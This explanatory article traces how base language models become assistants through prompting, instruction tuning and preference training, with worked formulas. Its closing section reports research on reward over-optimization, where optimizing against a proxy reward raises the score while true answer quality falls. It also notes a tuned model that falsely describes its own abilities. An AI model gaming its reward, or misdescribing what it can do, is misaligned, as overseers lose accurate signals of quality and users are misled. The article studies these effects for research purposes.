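# From base language model to deployed assistant: what the training changes and why the result is hard to predict

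## What a base model does and what an assistant is expected to do

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. A large language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word that might come next. Developers first set the parameters by having the network predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. They call this phase pretraining and its product a base model. This training prepares a base model only to continue text. Turning it into a program that answers questions or writes code on request takes more training, which developers call post-training.

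### Predicting the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, use the phrase "so long and thanks for" as their example. Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program draws one word at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the word to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. If the draw comes out as "all", the next distribution puts "the" at 0.77 and "your" at 0.17. Longer continuations have probabilities too, found by multiplying along the way:

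P(w₁, w₂, … | context) = P(w₁ | context) × P(w₂ | context, w₁) × …

So "all the" should turn up in 0.44 × 0.77 of the draws, or about 34%. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Little here depends on the difference.)

A program could also take the most likely word every time, but the text would then be the same on every run, and rather dull and repetitive, as Barolo (2026) notes in *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide for researchers. Most systems sample instead, with a setting called temperature, τ, that controls how often they pick less likely words. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. If the four words above are the only candidates, then at τ = 0.5 "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At τ = 2, "all" falls to 0.35 and "that" rises to 0.15. Anyone who judges a model by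 one reply is therefore judging it by one sample, and the next may differ.

Jurafsky and Martin explain that a next-word predictor can answer questions because answers are likely continuations of questions. If a base model is given "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", "Charles" becomes a very likely next word, followed by "Darwin", because the web is full of question-and-answer lists. This works only if the prompt looks like text that an answer would follow.

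### One request, two replies

A base model often doesn't do what it is asked. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, reprint two failures from early work with GPT-3, the base model OpenAI released in 2020. When asked to "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences", the model added another request, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued the sentence in English, writing that the dog crossed the road.

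In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a post-trained version of GPT-3. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) quotes its reply to the moon request, which begins "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw" and is roughly what a parent would want. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI at the time, told Axios that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". On a webpage, a line asking for an explanation for a six-year-old could easily belong to a list of such lines, so GPT-3's line about gravity is a good prediction.

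Newer base models behave the same way. Barolo gave the same instruction to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Ministral 3, a small model from the French company Mistral. The base version treated the instruction as text to complete, and the tuned version answered it.

People expect an assistant to do much more than answer questions. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) summarized the role as being helpful, honest and harmless. Such an assistant attempts the task, asks for missing details, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, describes its own abilities accurately, and politely refuses requests such as help building a bomb. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) added that an advanced assistant should plan and carry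 out sequences of actions for its user. Pretraining does not directly aim at any of this. When a base model answers accurately, it does so because accurate answers are common in that kind of text.

### An assistant made from a prompt

The simplest way to turn a base model into an assistant leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Askell and colleagues put fourteen invented conversations, totaling 4,600 words, before the user's input. Each is between a human and an AI assistant that is always polite, helpful and accurate. The user's question then reads as the start of a fifteenth conversation, and the most likely continuation is a reply in the same assistant's voice. The character whose replies the model produces is called the assistant persona. When the model generates "Human:", the label for the other speaker, the program ends the reply. Without that rule, the model would go on to write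 the user's next question as well.

Later prompts of this kind are much shorter. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) includes one that opens with "Below is a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant", sets a few rules about tone and safety, and then gives three sample exchanges labeled "Query:" and "Answer:".

Two of the researchers wrote the Anthropic prompt ad hoc, before they had built any tests, but it improved the models' choices on about two hundred comparisons between better and worse replies. Their choices improved even on the items about harm, although the assistant in the prompt's fourteen conversations never refuses anything. With the prompt, the smaller models wrote worse code, while the two largest, at 13 and 52 billion parameters, wrote better code.

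So why did developers go further? Part of the answer is cost. These models could take in at most 8,192 tokens at once, so the prompt used up more than half the space, and the computer had to handle it again for each conversation. Askell and colleagues had a remedy for this, which they called context distillation: train the model to give, without the prompt, the probabilities it would have given with it. In symbols, the training minimises

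D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the model in training and D_KL measures how far apart two distributions are. Human raters still preferred the version with the full prompt, though only in about 53% of comparisons.

Distillation does not remove a deeper limit of prompting, which is that the model only imitates what a helpful-sounding assistant would plausibly say. Askell and colleagues give the example of a reply wrongly implying that the model can book a flight. They wanted a model that is honest about its own abilities, but sample conversations may only teach it to sound honest.

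There was also direct evidence that training works better than prompting. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 was given a prefix prompting it to follow instructions. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without the prefix. These raters had supplied the training data, but others who had supplied none favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the first group was not just rewarding its own taste.

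### The stages of post-training

Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages after pretraining, in this order:

1. **Instruction tuning**, or supervised fine-tuning, continues next-word training on example requests paired with good answers.
2. **Preference training** uses pairs of answers to the same request, and makes the one that people or AI judges preferred more likely and the other less so.
3. **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** has the model attempt problems with a clear right answer, and strengthens whatever led to attempts that pass an automatic check.

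*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents the same sequence. It also covers a variant in which reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model, so the usual order is not required. Users interact with the deployed assistant, which is the trained model plus the instructions, tools, memory and filters that a company adds.

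### How untouched is a base model?

Developers of many current models mix instruction data into pretraining, usually near the end. Comparing one of these base models with the assistant made from it therefore does not cleanly isolate the effect of post-training.

According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the late-pretraining mixture for OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, contains 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions with answers. The model produced by this phase is still called a base model.

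The best measurement of what such data does comes from the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which compares two versions of the same partly trained model. One finished pretraining on natural text alone and the other on a mix containing 7% instruction data, with everything else kept the same. The instruction data raised scores enough to reorder public rankings of base models, adding about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, with comparable gains in mathematics and coding.

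In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) found a pattern of internal activity that separates explanations by analogy from literal ones in every base model he examined. He then added that pattern artificially while the models were writing. In the Gemma 2 base models, whose developers kept instruction data out of pretraining, this changed the output very little. In the Qwen 2.5 base models, whose developers included instruction data, it already had some effect on how the models explained things. The two families differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Index experiment, but it also suggests that being a "base" model is a matter of degree.

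Base models may also be trained on text that assistants wrote, since the web now holds a great deal of it. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that we can't rule out such text in the training data of recent base models like Llama or Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of it.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models, accept that the boundary is fuzzy but think the distinction survives. They argue that pretraining data may include correct answers, but nobody removes the wrong ones, whereas post-training data consists of deliberately chosen successes. That seems right about what each phase is for, but comparing a released base model with its assistant still leaves out the effect of the earlier instruction data, so it will tend to understate the overall effect of instruction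 data.

### Capability and disposition

Chan and colleagues give an example of a second trap. Textbooks sometimes show a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base model given a multiple-choice question may continue with "C. The answer is incorrect because...", which is sensible textbook prose. A scoring program that reads only the "C" records a failure, but the same model might well choose the right option under a prompt that made a correct answer the natural continuation.

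A model's capability is what it can do under some prompt, and its disposition is what it tends to do when someone asks in the ordinary way. The scoring program in the example measured disposition and reported it as capability. As a working test, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) suggests that a model has an ability if a prompt in plain language can consistently bring it out. By that standard, GPT-3 may have been able to explain the moon landing to a child. OpenAI said that its further training of GPT-3, which used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, mostly "unlocks" abilities the model already had.

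The word "consistently" is needed because right answers can also mislead. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," where "Sam made dinner" follows logically. They paired each prompt with a version whose second sentence was "Sam made dinner", where concluding that Ann had lunch is a fallacy. Most of the models usually completed both versions the same way, by naming the person the second sentence left out and copying what the first sentence said about them. That produces a valid conclusion only in the first version, so a test using that version alone would have made the models seem to reason logically. The experiment covered only base models, so it doesn't show how their post-trained versions would do.

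### A narrow assistant, and three comparisons

Assistants existed long before large language models, and many were built for one job. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook chapter on frame-based dialogue systems, trace the design of these systems to GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977. Such a system uses a frame, a set of slots that each have a fixed set of possible values. For a system that books restaurant tables, the slots might be cuisine, district, party size, date and time. The system asks for whichever slot is empty ("For how many people?") and matches the reply against the permitted values. Once the frame is full, it looks up a table and inserts the details into a prewritten sentence. It can mishear "Tuesday" as "Thursday", but it can't give bad medical advice because none of its templates contain any. Gabriel and colleagues point out that even Siri and Alexa started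 out with narrow AI for tasks such as working out which command the user meant.

A designer can list almost everything the booking system might do, but nobody can do this for a general assistant. This is the basis of the argument that narrow systems are easier to predict. Askell and colleagues observed in 2021 that a system open to any input in ordinary language can fail in "myriad ways".

Predictability here means how well a given observer can say in advance whether a system will succeed at a given task, so it depends on both the observer and the task. A developer with thousands of test results may forecast quite accurately that an assistant will get 90% of tax questions right, but a user with one tax question can't tell from that figure whether the assistant will answer it correctly.

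How predictable an assistant seems also depends on what it is compared with. It may well be easier to predict than its own base model, because a request about the moon now gets an answer about the moon. It is probably much harder to predict than a booking system. Whether it behaves as users expect depends partly on the users, because someone who takes fluent prose as a sign of sound arithmetic will be surprised by mistakes that a warier person would anticipate.

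## Teaching a model to follow instructions from examples

Instruction tuning continues the next-word prediction of pretraining, but only on examples that pair a request with a good answer. After enough examples, the model's most likely continuation of a request is an answer, even when the prompt contains no sample conversations.

### How one example changes the model

Developers collect requests from users, hired writers or public datasets and pair each one with an answer that a person or another model wrote. A program then puts each pair into a fixed format called the chat template, which uses special markers to show where each message starts and ends and who is speaking. The usual roles are the user, the assistant and the "system", which holds standing instructions from whoever runs the product. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model family from Switzerland, describes a fourth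 role for the developer, whose message lists the tools that the model can use.

The deployed model receives each user message inside the same template, so a new request looks like the training examples. Users don't normally see the template's text, which differs between models. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints two such templates. The Dream-7B template puts the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" before the user's message, and the LLaDA-8B template doesn't. The Apertus template adds an empty system message if nobody has supplied one, so that nothing a user types can end up in the system message slot.

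Templates also let a model learn when to stop. With Anthropic's prompted assistant, a program had to detect the label "Human:" and cut the reply off there. In instruction tuning, every example answer ends with an end-of-turn marker, which the model learns to produce as it would any other word. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an experiment led from Meta, used a new marker because the model might already have associated the old one, which ended documents in pretraining, with something else.

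The training itself lowers a number, the loss, which is large when the model gives the example answer a low probability:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(wₜ | request, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the answer, θ stands for the model's parameters, and the sum runs over the answer only. Each probability depends on the user's request, but this training doesn't teach the model to predict the request itself.

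Suppose the request is "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and the answer is "Charles Darwin" plus the end marker. A base model might already give "Charles" a probability of 0.5 and "Darwin" 0.9, but the marker only 0.1, because web text seldom stops there. Using natural logarithms, these contribute 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30 to the loss. The marker accounts for about three-quarters of the total, so training can reduce the loss most by making the marker more likely.

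### InstructGPT's 13,000 requests

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for this kind of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. The contractors wrote the first requests themselves, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 requests phrased as instructions. Most later requests came from customers trying out early versions of the new model. The tuning set held about 13,000 requests, each with an answer from a contractor.

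This stage took a little over 0.1 percent as much computation as pretraining GPT-3. In *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, Türkoğlu (2026) reports 4.9 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, for this stage and 3,640 for pretraining. The comparison leaves out the contractors' wages.

The content of the examples mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned one version of GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from FLAN, the collection of academic tasks later used to train OLMo 2, and another on as many from T0, a similar collection. The FLAN version won about 30% of comparisons against the model tuned on the contractors' answers, and the T0 version won 27%. Academic collections tend to contain tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and short questions. These tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while about 57% were for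 open-ended writing or brainstorming.

The finished InstructGPT also went through preference training, so instruction tuning alone doesn't account for its best-known results. Raters preferred it to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included sample answers. When a task supplied a text to work from, as in summarizing, InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. More than 96% of the training data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet the model could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages.

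### Millions of examples, mostly from other models

Developers now use far more examples, but most say little about them, as *Tulu 3* (2024) points out. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, gives a full account. The team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion parameters, and used 9.01 million examples, about 700 times as many as InstructGPT's tuning stage. All the examples came from 17 public datasets, and the team paid nobody to write new answers. In many of the datasets, other models, such as DeepSeek-R1, wrote the answers.

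The number of examples of each kind of task is a poor measure of how much a model trains on it. In the Rufus-Air data, general tool-use tasks make up 40% of the examples but only 14% of the tokens that count toward the loss. Mathematics and multi-step coding make up 19% of the examples but 49% of those tokens, because their answers are so long. Of the 44.5 billion tokens in the data, 27.0 billion count toward the loss. The rest are system messages, users' turns and tool output, which the model reads but isn't trained to write.

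*Olmo 3* describes a similar recipe for its reasoning model, which writes out its working before answering. The 7-billion-parameter version was trained on about 2.27 million examples. The largest source was a set of 753,000 mathematics answers, with up to 16 different solutions to each problem. The corresponding model that doesn't write out its reasoning was trained on a different mix of about 2.1 million examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses that mix and reports that it includes 302,406 examples based on WildChat, a collection of real people's chatbot conversations, and 227,579 examples of tool use.

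A model trained on other models' answers also learns their habits. The Olmo team therefore removed answers that mentioned other AI developers, along with reasoning that contained many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. They also added 290 examples about the model's own identity. To choose the mix of training data, they tuned trial models on 100,000 reasoning examples plus up to 100,000 from one other source. These trials showed that adding data for one ability can weaken another. Adding requests with checkable conditions, such as a required format, raised the score on IFEval, which tests this skill, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0.

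| Model | Described by | Examples | Who wrote the answers | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Ouyang and colleagues | about 13,000 | contractors | 16 |
| LIMA | Zhou and colleagues | 1,000 | mostly forum users and the researchers | 15 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | *Olmo 3* | 2.27 million | mostly other models | 2 |
| Rufus-Air | Chang and colleagues | 9.01 million | in many cases, other models | 3 |

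The loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. Over the first pass through the Rufus-Air data, it fell from 0.84 to 0.42 per token, which means the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 0.43 to 0.66. The loss kept falling for two more passes, but scores on separate tests had leveled off during the first. In InstructGPT, training beyond the first pass made the tuned model worse at predicting contractors' answers that it hadn't trained on, but raters liked its replies better. Zhou and colleagues saw much the same with LIMA and picked their final version by judging its replies.

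After tuning alone, Rufus-Air scored 88.3 on IFEval, compared with 83.0 for the finished assistant that GLM's own developer had made from the same base model. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Rufus-Air scored 68.2 and that assistant scored 73.9.

### Does tuning teach anything except format?

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA to test their superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while tuning teaches the model which format to use with people. If that is right, a small number of good examples should be enough for tuning.

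"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 example requests and answers. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories. The researchers wrote another 200 and adapted the last 50 from a public collection. They chose varied requests but kept the answers in a consistent, helpful style. People compared the replies of the resulting model, LIMA, with those of the leading assistants of April 2023 on 300 requests. They rated LIMA's replies as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had also had preference training. LIMA also beat a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples.

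When Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, the quality of its replies did not improve. Filtering out poor answers from the training data raised quality by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 examples of longer conversations to LIMA's training data reduced its failures in live conversation from 15 of 42 turns to 1 of 46.

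These tests mostly measure whether a reply looks helpful. ChatGPT did the grading in the quantity experiment, and its grades may well have reflected tone and completeness more than errors. When a user asks LIMA to order a pizza, for example, it replies that it can't because it lacks the user's credit card details and address. The format is perfect, but the reason is false, because LIMA couldn't order a pizza even with those details. Askell and colleagues worried about this kind of false self-description in prompted assistants.

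Tests of reasoning gave critics a stronger case. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 examples from the task being tested, either grade-school math or questions that take several lookups to answer. Tuning on the task's own examples worked far better. The critics also found that scores on many tasks keep rising with more data, so a few examples generally don't provide all the benefit of tuning. The Rufus-Air run fits this, since its scores leveled off only well after the first thousand examples, during a first pass over nine million.

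Evidence from inside the networks is also mixed. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the successive layers that process text in OLMo 2 and Mistral models, before and after tuning. The middle layers hardly changed and the last few changed most, as one would expect if tuning mainly adjusted how the model expresses its answers. But the layers that change most are apparently not the ones where tuning helps most. When the researchers tuned only the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, it solved 37.5% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, against 28% when they spread the same kind of tuning over all layers.

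Part of the trouble is that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format". Chang and colleagues, for example, call instruction tuning a stage that builds capability, but also write that it "elicits" capability.

### The hypothesis as a program length

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with something measurable. They start from a task T, such as solving grade-school mathematics problems, and a target score δ, such as 90% correct. The complexity of the task is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches the target:

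C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

A program that had to do this from nothing would presumably be very long, since it would need to handle English as well as arithmetic. Now let the program use a pretrained model with parameters θ for free:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

In this form, the hypothesis is that for many practical tasks the first number is large and the second is small. The difference is how much information the model contains about the task.

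No procedure can compute the shortest program in general, so the researchers looked for short ones, since the length of any working program is an upper limit on the minimum. They wrote Python scripts and counted any data included in a script towards its length, but not the standard software libraries. Some scripts put sample answers into a prompt. Others contained a compressed set of training examples and tuned the model on them, and the longest contained a small set of extra parameters. The main experiments used SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B after the first stage of pretraining. For Olmo 3, this was before the stage where the developers deliberately mix in instruction data.

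With no added program, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of 545 typed characters, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. On translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. The models needed many more bits to reach their best scores on IFEval, which tests whether they follow checkable instructions. These scores took slightly over ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, still far less than the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

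Because the definition includes a target score, it is also compatible with the critics' finding. A model can need far more bits to reach its best score than to reach a good one. Olmo 3 32B could reach 78.4% on mathematics with a program of around 1.2 million bits, the size of a small image file. The last six points took about 275 times as many bits as the first 72.2%, at least with the programs the researchers found, and even their largest programs scored only slightly higher.

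The researchers then ran the same search on finished assistants. Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score and 25 million for IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made almost no difference. Practice may explain some of this, since the post-training data for both models included training material for these two tests. SmolLM3's mathematics score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%, so post-training produced a gain that the search had not produced in the pretrained model.

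This is good evidence that adapting a pretrained model to a task can take very little added information. But the measure counts bits of any kind, so we can't tell from it whether that information is only about format. A few thousand bits of worked problems could convey a method for solving them as well as a layout for the answer.

### What a failed test shows

The pretrained Olmo 3 32B failed most grade-school mathematics problems when tested in the plain way, but 545 characters of code were enough to show that it could do the subject. LIMA looked similarly bad at conversation without its thirty example conversations. In another LIMA experiment, as few as six examples determined whether the model could produce text with a complex structure.

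So a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The evidence is stronger if the testers also tried good prompts and some tuning on the task, and strongest if they tried a great deal of tuning. Even then, they have shown only that they didn't find a way, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues' method gives upper limits on program length, and a shorter program might always exist. A success is easier to interpret if the model hadn't seen the test questions before. To reduce that risk, Chang and colleagues removed 4,187 examples that overlapped with their tests or might have.

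How much this matters depends on what is being predicted. Repeated failures on ordinary requests are good evidence of an assistant's disposition, and a user with a similar request needs to know nothing more. But they provide little evidence about its capability, which a developer or regulator needs to know if somebody else might tune the model, especially if its parameters are public and anyone can train it on a thousand more examples.

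### Examples that state facts the model doesn't know

The loss treats every example answer as correct, whether or not it is true and whether or not the base model could have learned it from its earlier training. Suppose an example gives the Swedish town of Lund as the birthplace of an obscure botanist, and the base model puts the probability of "Lund" at 0.001. That one word adds 6.9 to the loss, ten times as much as "Charles" in the Darwin example, and training can reduce it only by making "Lund" more likely. The model may learn the fact. It may also learn to name a plausible town whenever a user asks where an obscure person was born, because doing so lowers the loss on many such examples.

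In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) investigated whether tuning a model on new facts makes it hallucinate, or present false or unsupported statements as fact. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the larger the share of new facts in the tuning data, the more the tuned model hallucinated. *Gradual Learning* (2024) recounts that tuning on facts the model would probably have got right anyway instead improved accuracy on test questions and preserved more of what the model already knew.

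*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* also summarizes two later studies of how the damage spreads. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a tuned model gets a question it can't answer, it imitates the answers its training examples gave to other questions it couldn't answer. If those examples confidently named a town, the reply will too. This suggests writing "I don't know" as the example answer to such questions. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts, so "Lund" might turn up as the birthplace of other people.

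InstructGPT's lower rate of made-up information is consistent with these findings. It was measured on tasks that gave the model the source text, whereas most of the work on new facts has tested short questions that a model must answer from memory. The same round of training can make an assistant more faithful to a document and less reliable at recalling obscure facts, such as a little-known person's birthplace.

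To avoid the problem, a developer would have to check each example against what the particular base model already knows. The filters that *Olmo 3* and Chang and colleagues describe for their tuning data instead screen for flaws such as unfinished answers, faulty code, broken formatting and overlap with test questions, so a true and well-written answer about the botanist would pass them all.

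## Training on preferences and checkable rewards

Instruction tuning needs a good example answer for every request, but people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. In the later stages of post-training, the developer scores the model's own answers, using judges' preferences or automatic checks, and trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The assistant therefore gets better at whatever the score measures, which may not be what the developer wanted.

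### From comparisons to a score

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure. An instruction-tuned model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. The developer collects many such pairs and trains a reward model on them. This is often a copy of the tuned model with an extra output layer, so that it returns a single number, the score r, instead of next-word probabilities. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a prediction of the judge's choice:

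P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, which raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected answer's.

Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The scores also don't show why judges disagreed. If 60% of judges choose A over B, the best-fitting score for A is about 0.4 higher than for B, whether all the judges found the choice close or two groups had strong, opposite preferences.

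### How far to move from the starting model

A reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from. A language model trained to get the highest possible score could drift toward odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the starting model:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

Here x is the request, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started as. E is the average over the answers that π produces. D_KL is the same measure of distance between distributions that appeared in context distillation, and β sets the price. The best possible π has a simple form:

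π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The policy π* gives each answer a probability proportional to its old one times exp(r/β), and dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β log Z(x) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change the first term, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

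Take an invented request with just three possible answers, one hedged, one confident and one that reads "I don't know".

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 0.50 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Confident | 0.30 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

At β = 1, the three starting probabilities are multiplied by 1, 2.72 and 0.37, which gives 0.50, 0.82 and 0.07. Dividing each by their total, 1.39, gives the new probabilities. Halving β squares the multipliers, so the confident answer's multiplier becomes 7.39. The hedged answer's probability falls even though its reward is neutral, because the confident answer takes a larger share. Whether the confident answer is true affects the calculation only through the reward.

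A real model has too many possible answers for a program to compute Z(x). Instead, the program repeatedly samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the parameters slightly, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). According to Türkoğlu, this took 60 petaflop/s-days for InstructGPT, about twelve times as much computation as instruction tuning. This training also lowered the model's scores on some public language tests, a side effect known as an alignment tax. Mixing in some ordinary pretraining partly reversed the drop.

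### Preference training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution can be turned around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model it would produce:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Both belong to the same request, so the β log Z(x) terms cancel:

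P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( β log[π*(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π*(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. The developer can replace π* with the model in training, π, and minimize the negative logarithm of this expression over the preference pairs. This method, called direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model and no new answers during training. In the invented example at β = 1, the logarithm of the probability ratio is about 0.67 for the confident answer and −0.33 for the hedged one. The difference is 1, which equals the gap between their rewards.

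Each DPO training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes for pairs where the current model ranks the rejected answer higher. In a summarization test judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries were preferred to the reference summaries about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. This was evidence that DPO, the simpler method, could work, but the models had at most six billion parameters, so the test didn't establish that it would do better at every size.

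### Written principles in place of raters

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and someone has to read the harmful answers. Developers can instead have another language model compare each pair of answers, with people supplying only a written rubric. Rafailov and colleagues mention this approach.

Anthropic introduced the best-known version in 2022 and called it constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. A model then receives a request, two answers marked "A" and "B", and one of the principles, and compares how well the answers fit that principle. The probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" become the label. As before, the labels are used to train a reward model, and the reward model's scores are used to train the assistant.

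A written list of principles is easier to publish and change than the tastes of forty contractors. But the judging model has to apply a principle like "be honest" to each pair of answers, and its blind spots affect the labels. If it misses a false claim in a fluent answer, the label won't account for the error.

### When the score goes up and the answers get worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized too far against an imperfect reward model. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked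 the gold model's scores for the resulting answers.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the small reward model's score kept climbing. This is over-optimization. If d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Best-of-n means writing n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. Its true gain is largest at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b, where the constants a and b depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

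Part of the explanation is noise. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Choosing high-scoring answers then selects for errors that raise the score as much as for quality, so only half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind would make the true gain smaller than the apparent one, but not negative. As Gao and colleagues point out, the fall after the peak must have some other cause. One plausible cause is that the optimized answers no longer resemble the ones the reward model learned to score.

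Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The β penalty helped less than one might hope. It stopped the model from moving as far, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it, so it worked like stopping training early. (Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.)

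Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data can take a model. In their simplified mathematical setting, the true gain is at most roughly

σ_r · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

where K is the allowed divergence, M the number of comparisons, p the share of possible answers relevant to a given request, and σ_r the spread in true quality. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimization. More data helps, but very slowly. When data is the limit, doubling the gain means raising pM to its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. The predicted shape also fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled up to 300,000 pairs.

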